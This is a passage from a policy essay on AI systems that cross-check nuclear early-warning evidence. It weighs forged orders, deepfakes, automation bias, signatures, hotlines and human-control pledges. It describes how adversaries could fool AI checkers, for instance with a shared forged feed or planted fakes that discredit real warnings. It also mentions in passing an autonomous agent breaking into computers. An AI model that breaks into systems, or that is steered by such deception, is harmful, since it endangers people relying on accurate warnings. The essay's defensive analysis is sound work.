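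Checkers that reported separately to several command posts would face the same problem. Digital signatures on their verdicts would largely solve it. A single program that counted the votes and sent everyone the same result would also largely solve it, but an adversary could then attack that program instead.

None of this helps when honest participants share a false input. Suppose South gives the forged mobilisation order to four checkers, and all four accurately tell one another what it contains. They meet both of Lamport, Shostak and Pease's requirements, because they agree on a message and it is the one South sent them. But the procedure does not test whether North's general staff wrote the order. Lamport and his co-authors recognised this limit and advised taking any important input from several separate devices.

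### Making a real attack look fake

More suspicious checkers will reject more forgeries, but they will also reject more genuine warnings unless they get better at telling real evidence from fake. An adversary planning an attack could exploit this by mixing obvious fakes with the genuine evidence.

Suppose North really is preparing to fire. It leaks its own genuine order with one unit number changed, and posts last year's satellite picture of launchers on the road. South's checkers correctly find that the number is wrong and the picture is old. Officers who concluded from these findings that North was not mobilising would be wrong. This is a form of the liar's dividend in which the liar creates the fakes as well as the doubt. If confirmation requires all the checkers to agree, North can block it by getting just one to flag the evidence as doubtful.

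Officers could partly protect themselves by treating an exposed fake as no evidence either way. Once they discard the fake picture, their estimate of the chance of an attack should return to where it stood before the picture appeared. It should drop below that level only if forgers are more likely to be active when no attack is coming, but an attacker with something to hide also has a good reason to forge evidence.

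The NATO Joint Warfare Centre (2025) describes a non-nuclear example. After a sarin attack killed many people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, Russia ran what the centre calls a deliberate campaign to confuse intelligence, spread doubt among the allies and delay action. The United States backed away from air strikes and accepted a deal that Russia had brokered. The centre probably overstates the campaign's effect, because Britain's parliament had already voted against joining the strikes and President Obama had asked Congress for an approval he might not have got. Still, UN inspectors did not publish their confirmation of sarin until 16 September, two days after the deal, and they did not say who had used it. The allies had almost four weeks to argue about real evidence, but a president facing a missile warning would have only minutes.

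### The time a disagreement takes

Three honest, independent checkers that are each right 95 per cent of the time will disagree in about 14 per cent of cases. Whether the checkers save time depends on what officers do in those cases.

Two specialists argued over a related question in *PONI Live Debate* (2025), hosted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, said that AI should process warning data faster to give the president longer to decide. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security replied that officials who don't know whether to trust an algorithm's recommendation may only get more noise.

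They could both be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers take five minutes to assess a warning on their own. When the checkers agree, officers get a usable answer in one minute. When the checkers disagree, officers spend three more minutes reading the objections and then make their own five-minute assessment, for a total of nine. Ordinary warnings take about 2.1 minutes on average, so the checkers save nearly three minutes. But an adversary who can fool one checker can cause a disagreement whenever it wants, and officers would then finish four minutes later than if they had no checkers.

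Officers could avoid most of that loss by starting their own assessment immediately and receiving the checkers' findings at a fixed time, whether or not the checks are finished. They would still need time to read the objections, and a submarine-launched missile might arrive too soon for that.

Leaders can also set different rules for different decisions. One checker's confirmation could be enough to wake a senior officer or request another satellite reading, because these steps take little effort and the other side can't see them. Launching airborne command posts or scattering missiles should require more confirmation, because an opponent may see these moves and respond. An irreversible step such as a launch should never depend on the checkers' votes alone, since even a unanimous vote may rest on one forged data feed.

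Leaders need to decide in advance what to do if the checkers are still split at the deadline. For a state that could retaliate later, waiting is the safer default. An adversary might learn this and try to cause a split during a real attack, but it would gain little if the defender can still respond after waiting. A state that might lose its ability to retaliate by waiting has no safe default, and better voting rules can't change that.

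### Whether officials would trust too little

The Institute for Security and Technology exercise suggests that people might give the checkers' findings too little weight, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that they weigh them correctly. Its players included AI researchers and senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office. Over a series of rounds, AI took on more of the work, from its first use in nuclear command to merged data streams, decision support and targeting. In one round, an adversary attacked the decision-support system.

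Players expressed more confidence in advice from people than in advice from machines. The institute did not measure how much more, which it said deserved further study, so it is unclear whether players would have rejected good advice from a machine. Some players thought that people overestimate how accurate human intelligence is. If they were right, the preference could have been a mistake.

The policymakers' distrust also seemed to have little to do with the quality of the systems. The AI researchers asked whether the systems in the game were realistic, while the policymakers distrusted whatever was hard to understand. The policymakers largely accepted a tool for reducing casualties but were much more divided over one that estimated the risk of escalation, which is closer to what a checker would do. Some were willing to leave AI systems running in a crisis to see how accurate they were,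 but not to rely on them. That could be a sensible way to introduce checkers, although officers who can see a checker's verdict may find it hard to ignore.

Other officials may be less wary. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025) presented members of the British public and of Parliament with imaginary Russian nuclear threats, some of them backed by an automated launch system. The public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the researchers found no significant effect among the politicians. Launching weapons is a very different job from checking evidence, so the study provides little evidence about checkers, but it does suggest that the players in one exercise may not represent every government.

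### Whether officers would trust too much

The opposite problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. In the CSIS debate, Scharre gave the example of the Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Human operators were nominally in control, he said, but did not understand how the automation would behave in unfamiliar conditions.

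On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew. The British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had taught them to recognise general types of threat rather than false alarms. Ten days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

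The Patriot crews had more reason to act quickly than a president usually would, because they believed a missile was heading for them. The Tornado also wasn't giving the electronic signal that should have identified it as friendly, so the crew had misleading evidence besides the machine's classification. But in both cases a person had the authority to stop the launch and didn't. Keeping a human in the loop gives little protection if that person has no time or training to question the machine's output.

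Experiments have found the same tendency in safe settings. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of a set of events, compared with 59 per cent for those with a highly reliable aid that failed to mention the same events. Participants also followed the aid's wrong recommendations when accurate gauges contradicted it. In a follow-up published in 2000, two-person crews made these errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow bad recommendations, but no better at noticing what the aid had missed. Officers who relied on checkers could therefore be most vulnerable when the checkers wrongly dismissed an attack and nothing on the screen drew attention to it.

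How much people know about AI may explain why some trust it too little and others too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with suggestions from an AI or a human analyst. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports that people with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and those with more knowledge struck a better balance. Familiarising officials with AI could therefore turn the distrust seen in the Institute for Security and Technology exercise into excessive trust before they learned to judge it well.

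### NATO's deepfake exercise

Military planners in a 2025 NATO exercise may have trusted good information too little and a fake too much. According to Rauschenbach, in *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, the experienced planners received detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat, along with a fabricated news video suggesting that there was. They repeatedly ignored the reports and ordered military action in the fictional region, even though they also had trusted analytical tools available.

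Rauschenbach works for Reality Defender, which made the deepfakes for the exercise and sells software to detect them. She concludes that armed forces urgently need such software. She doesn't say how many planners took part or describe a comparison group that saw only the accurate reports. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have ordered action anyway. The planners also faced hostile AI analysis tools, so it is hard to attribute their decisions to the video alone.

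NATO does seem to have run such an experiment, but the striking result is so far only a vendor's claim. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *GLOW 2025* (2025) lists an experiment on the "Cognitive Impact of Artificial Intelligence", in which three companies and eight experts studied how AI affects the decisions of operators and commanders. This is probably the same project, but the announcement doesn't name the companies, mention deepfakes or give a result. Two reports on the programme's closing event in October, NCIA's *Innovation Continuum 2025 successfully wraps up in Türkiye* (2025) and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO’s Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025), don't mention the finding either.

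### False confidence from agreement

Agreement among several AIs could make automation bias worse, because people are poor at noticing when sources that agree all got their information from the same place. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil gave people several news articles that reached the same conclusion, based either on different original sources or on a single one. Participants were equally confident in the conclusion in both cases, even immediately after saying that separate sources would be more convincing.

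Three checkers that have read the same forged feed are like the articles with one source. Officers might therefore give the checkers' agreement far too much weight, even if they had learned that shared evidence is a problem. The effect on intelligence officers could be smaller, because they are trained to trace sources and the study's participants were ordinary people reading about topics that didn't affect them.

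A good record could add to the false confidence. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, a report on the CSIS debate, describes Scharre's concern that an AI could perform well in peacetime, lead officers to stop thinking for themselves, and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. Years of correct, unanimous verdicts on test launches and falling rocket bodies would be almost no evidence that the checkers could catch a deception nobody has tried yet.

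### What the report should show

A better report would make it obvious how much separate evidence there is. It would give the number of independent sources before the number of checkers, and the actual vote instead of "confirmed". In the forged-order scenario, suppose South has sent its drone at minute 5. At minute 15 its officers might see this:

- **Has North ordered its missile brigades to prepare to fire?** Unresolved.
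- **Independent evidence:** At most two items, the order and the radio intercept. One forger could have made both. None comes from South's own sensors.
- **Order:** Two checkers find that it matches genuine orders. One finds an outdated unit number.
- **Intercept:** Possible signs of synthetic speech.
- **Satellite picture:** All three checkers match it to last year's picture. It counts neither for nor against a mobilisation, and nor do the two news reports that cite it.
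- **Next direct evidence:** Drone picture due at minute 45, 15 minutes before the deadline.

An officer could read this in under a minute and would know what to wait for.

It is harder to decide whether to add a probability. With a number, officers would remember that attacks are rare and would not treat "confirmed" as "certain". But the number would depend on guesses about how often adversaries attack or deceive, and players in the Institute for Security and Technology exercise worried about bias when officials turn probabilities into policy. Reporting a range, along with the assumption that affects it most, would be more honest than reporting a single figure.

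The reasons in the report also need to be ones an officer can check. Scharre pointed out that a language model's explanation of its answer, like a person's, may not be the real cause of that answer. If a checker says "The unit number is out of date," an officer can look up the number, whatever led the checker to say it. That makes it much more useful than "The tone seems wrong for a North general," for which the officer can only take the checker's word.

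A human briefer could help by answering questions about the findings. The Institute for Security and Technology lists human briefing of some AI outputs among the measures states could agree on. But telling a president that "all three systems agree" reduces the findings to a single verdict. The briefer should first explain that all three systems used the same feed.

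## Safeguards that do not rely on AIs judging content

Even a well-designed report from the checkers can only describe the evidence that reached them. Other safeguards don't require anyone to judge whether that evidence is convincing, and they affect different parts of the timing condition set out earlier. A deception works if leaders believe it (at time *B*) before contrary evidence reaches them (at *R*) and before their deadline (*D*). Authentication can stop officials from believing a forgery. New observations and calls to the other side can make *R* earlier, and a different nuclear posture can make *D* later. Most government promises are that a human will make the decision, which changes none of these times.

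### Signed messages

A digital signature shows that a message came from someone who holds a secret key. The sender's computer reduces the message to a short string of digits, called a hash, and combines it with the key to make the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message. If an intruder changes "0 missiles" to "200 missiles" on the way, the hash changes and the check fails. A serial number inside the message lets the receiver reject a genuine warning that an intruder has recorded and sent again. Signing and checking take a fraction of a second, so they use almost no warning time.

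Signatures might have exposed NORAD's false alarms, depending on which machines signed the data. If the satellites and radars had signed their readings in 1979, and the displays had shown only missiles that matched a signed reading, the missiles in the test scenario would not have appeared. If only NORAD's central computers had signed the data, they would have put a valid signature on the false attack.

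A genuine message can also fail the signature check if jamming or a nuclear explosion has damaged it. A system that discarded such messages could miss a real attack, so it would be safer to display them marked as unverified. Stolen keys are a worse problem, because officers would trust forgeries signed with them more than if the system had never used signatures. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued themselves a false certificate for Google. Someone then used it to spy on Gmail users in Iran.

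Torges separates "integrity of command", which ensures that forces act only on genuine orders, from "soundness of command", which tests whether they should carry out those orders. Cryptography can provide only integrity. A signature on a piece of evidence likewise proves where it came from, but not that it is true.

Authentication can confirm who sent a message, but not whether the message is misleading. Suppose that, as a bluff, North's general staff signs a real order to mobilise, lets South obtain it and never moves a launcher. The signature is valid, but South would be wrong to conclude that North is preparing to fire. In a similar case in October 2022, Russia's defence minister told NATO counterparts that Ukraine was planning to use a dirty bomb, and better authentication would only have confirmed that he was the caller.

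Signatures would also do little against the forged mobilisation order. South could verify the order only if North signed its secret orders in a way that outsiders could check, and North has no reason to help South do that. Cryptography protects a state's own sensors and orders far better than its intelligence about other states.

### Provenance records for images

A provenance record applies the same idea to pictures. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others formed in 2021. A compatible camera signs each picture at capture, along with the time and sometimes the place, and compatible editing software adds a signed entry for each change. If a satellite company signed its images in the same way, an analyst could check within seconds whether a picture came from that company and when it was taken.

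A missing record is weak evidence that a picture is fake until most real pictures have one. Suppose an analyst thinks a picture is equally likely to be real or fake, and that fakes never carry a valid record. If 5 per cent of real pictures carry one, its absence lowers the chance that this picture is real from 50 to 49 per cent. If 95 per cent of real pictures carried one, its absence would lower the chance to 5 per cent. Many websites also strip the record from uploaded pictures.

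For now, provenance is more useful for defending real evidence than for exposing fakes. A valid provenance record could have helped answer claims that the photograph of the graves in Minab was AI-generated. But a photographer in a repressive state may have good reason not to attach a time and place to a picture.

Records with valid signatures can be wrong too. In 2025 a user showed that a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture the camera had not taken, and Nikon revoked its certificates. Even a camera with no security flaws would sign a photograph of a decoy launcher or of a fake image on a screen.

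### Looking again

A new photograph of the garrison can expose a forged order and intercept even when more analysis of them would find no flaw, because the forgers don't control what the photograph shows. After the forged order appears, South also chooses where and when to look, so the forgers would have had to prepare for that choice before South made it.

In the earlier example, an analyst who treated all four kinds of evidence as independent put the chance of mobilisation at 86 per cent, while careful checking brought it down to about 5 per cent. Suppose South's drone then photographs the launchers in their sheds. To use invented numbers, the drone would see this 5 per cent of the time if North were mobilising, perhaps because it arrived too early, and 98 per cent of the time if North were not. The photograph therefore divides the odds of mobilisation by about 20. The careful estimate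 falls from about 5 per cent to 0.3 per cent, and even the careless one falls from 86 per cent to 24 per cent.

A Russian false alarm shows the value of a few more minutes of observation. On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket off Norway that resembled a US submarine-launched missile. The rocket was carrying scientific instruments, and Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The alert went as far as President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, though accounts differ on how close Russia came to acting on it. The alert ended when further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

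A second look can take minutes with a radar already covering the area, most of an hour with a drone, and many hours with a satellite if its next pass is hours away or clouds block its view. Missile warning procedures already include a second look through dual phenomenology. A state can still make a new observation misleading by placing decoys on its own territory, and photographs can't show what a commander intends.

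### Calling the other side

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct link the next year. It carried text because speech is easier to misunderstand. Text also rules out deception with a cloned voice, which is now possible. In 1971 the two governments agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war.

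A hotline helps only if people use it. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not promptly told it about the launch. India publicly admitted the accident only two days later. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

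Even when someone answers a call, a denial may be weak evidence. If South asked whether North had ordered its missile brigades to prepare to fire, North would say no whether or not it had. A call is more useful when it leads to an observation. For example, North could offer to open its sheds while South's drone flew past, which would be hard to fake if the launchers had left.

START I, the US–Soviet arms reduction treaty of 1991, provides a precedent. Either side could ask the other to display its mobile missile launchers in the open, with their shelter roofs open, so that satellites could count them. The other side had up to 12 hours to comply, which is far too slow for South's one-hour deadline, but two neighbours could agree on a faster version. This would work best against a third party's forgery, when both governments want the truth to come out. If North were the deceiver, it could use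 the call to waste South's time.

CATALINK, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, would extend crisis communication beyond pairs of states. The institute describes it as a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict or stopping it from escalating. Early outlines included short messages, several kinds of radio link in case the internet failed, and open designs that every participating government could inspect. No government has publicly adopted it. A more robust line would not have made India call sooner in 2022. This supports the argument in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency.

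### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a channel with China for incidents involving "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. China confirmed it the next day but called it a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which also promise a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear weapons or defines an incident.

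The channel seems meant to warn of AI systems that go wrong or are misused. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo gives the example of an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country. He says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would have the channel include deliberate attacks using AI, and says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. A forged mobilisation order might count under her definition, but probably not under Triolo's example alone, since no AI has malfunctioned or broken into anything.

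Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US-China AI dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings and that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The next talks were due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

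Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Economic officials may be the right people to discuss a company's runaway software, but they don't run missile warning systems. Unless the channel reaches the people who do, it would probably be too slow for a nuclear alert.

### Giving leaders longer to decide

The surest evidence of a nuclear attack is a nuclear explosion. A leader who waits for one before retaliating can't be tricked into retaliating by forged warnings alone, and an attacker gains much less by making real warnings look fake. A third party could still set off a stolen weapon and blame someone else.

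States can wait longer before launching by changing their plans or their weapons. Under a policy of no launch on warning, missiles stay ready but the leader doesn't fire them on sensor data alone. De-alerting makes the missiles slower to fire. In 2015 a commission of the disarmament group Global Zero, chaired by James Cartwright, a former commander of US nuclear forces, proposed changes that would make US and Russian missiles take 24 to 72 hours to prepare for launch.

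The main objection is that waiting weakens deterrence. The United States keeps about 400 missiles in silos whose locations Russia knows. An attacker that expected them to stay in their silos during an attack might be more willing to strike first. It might also hope to kill the president before he gave an order. De-alerting adds another danger. In a crisis, each side might race to make its missiles ready again, and each could see the other doing so by satellite.

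Supporters reply that an attacker couldn't escape retaliation by destroying the silos. Aiming two warheads at each silo would take about 800, more than half of the 1,550 that the New START treaty allowed each side until it expired in February 2026. US submarines at sea would survive, and each can carry about 90 warheads. Successors and airborne command posts could order retaliation if the president died. This reply is persuasive for the United States, which would lose some of its weapons by waiting but not its ability to retaliate. It doesn't fully address the point about a race to re-alert, which is a reason to prefer a policy of not launching on warning to de-alerting.

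A government could also adopt the policy privately. That could preserve deterrence, which depends on what the adversary thinks the leader would do, and still protect against deception, because the leader would actually follow the policy. US guidance issued in 2013 moved partly in this direction when it directed the Pentagon to reduce the role of launching under attack in its plans while keeping the ability to do so.

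The reply is much weaker for a state with a few dozen missiles at known bases, which might have none left if it waited. Such a state would need submarines or well-hidden mobile launchers before it could safely wait, and these take years and a lot of money to build. China has more weapons and more ways to hide them, yet it seems to be moving towards launching on warning.

### What governments have promised about human control

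Some of these promises cover the information that reaches a leader, while others cover only the decision or the order. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a person involved in every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. "Informing" would include assessing a warning. Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later that year, according to Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. The review is executive policy, which a later administration can replace.

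The promise that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima in November 2024 is narrower. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Chatham House calls this an agreement that other nuclear-armed states could join. Vaddi, who worked on US policy at the time, wouldn't call it an agreement, because it consists of the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting. He still counts it as a success because China rarely makes commitments on nuclear policy. The promise isn't legally binding, and neither side can easily check the other's compliance, because both closely guard how their armed forces use AI.

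Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it US policy that any use of AI must preserve the need for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* points out that this requirement leaves other problems unsolved, including poisoned training data and distorted warnings. The section also sets no penalty for violating the policy. A 2023 bill would have banned federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

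In late 2025 the UN General Assembly took up a new resolution, led by Mexico, on the risks of AI in nuclear command. It calls on nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control and to declare that AI will not start a nuclear attack by itself. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, about 115 states voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and eight voted against, including the United States and Russia. Resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so it would not bind those two countries even if they had voted for it.

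The newest promise is broader but less formal. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said, more generally, that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. The two countries have not explained what counts as a major operation or how either would monitor the other.

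The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for the dialogue and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

### Whether a human in control is protected

The forged mobilisation order would break none of these rules. It works by deceiving the people whose control the promises protect. South's leaders, all human, read the evidence, believe it and order their launchers to scatter. If the crisis worsened and they fired, a person would make that decision too.

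Even the 2022 American wording, the only one quoted here that clearly covers information, would not prevent this. Under it, a person would help assess a warning, but that person could be looking at the same false data. Experience with conventional weapons suggests that a human check may achieve little under pressure. Chatham House cites reports that Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, had a high error rate and that its operators had too little time to verify its recommendations.

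Promises to keep a person in the launch chain protect against one kind of deception, in which an adversary fools an automatic system that can launch weapons by itself. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, call automated retaliation highly risky and say that states should avoid it. A person in the chain can reject a false warning, as Petrov did, though a competent forger would try to give them no reason to doubt it.

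Chris McGuire, another former official, told ChinaTalk that banning AI from all of nuclear command would be a mistake, because AI could greatly improve early warning. If he is right, a promise that a human will make the final decision has to come with safeguards for the information that person receives. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed testing AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and staging attacks on the software and its users together. Such tests could show whether human control works when the evidence is false.

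### How these measures compare with cross-checking

| Measure | Deception it can stop | Deception it leaves | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-checking by AIs | Forgeries with flaws or inconsistencies | Flawless forgeries; evidence that fools every checker | Seconds to minutes, longer if the checkers disagree |
| Signed messages | Altered data and impostors on protected lines | False statements by genuine senders; fooled sensors; stolen keys | Under a second |
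| Image provenance | False claims about a picture's source or date, where records are common | Staged scenes; pictures without records | Seconds |
| New observation | False claims about things a sensor can see | Decoys; false claims about intentions | Minutes to many hours |
| Hotline | A third party's forgery, if both sides cooperate | Lies by the other government | Minutes, if someone answers |
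| No launch on warning | Forged warnings meant to provoke a launch | Forgeries meant to provoke smaller steps, such as scattering missiles | Delays retaliation until after an explosion |
| Promise of human control | Deception of a fully automatic launch system | Deception of the human | None |

Several of these measures work better together. Cross-checking can show which new observation would settle a question, a hotline can help arrange that observation, and signatures can protect the result on its way to the command centre. None of them gives a state with vulnerable weapons more time before it fears losing them.

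Governments may not adopt the most useful measures first. Torges argues that commanders readily accept safeguards against forged orders, because these protect their control, but resist safeguards that limit what they can order. By the same reasoning, a president should readily accept signatures but resist a rule against launching on warning, because it would take away an option.
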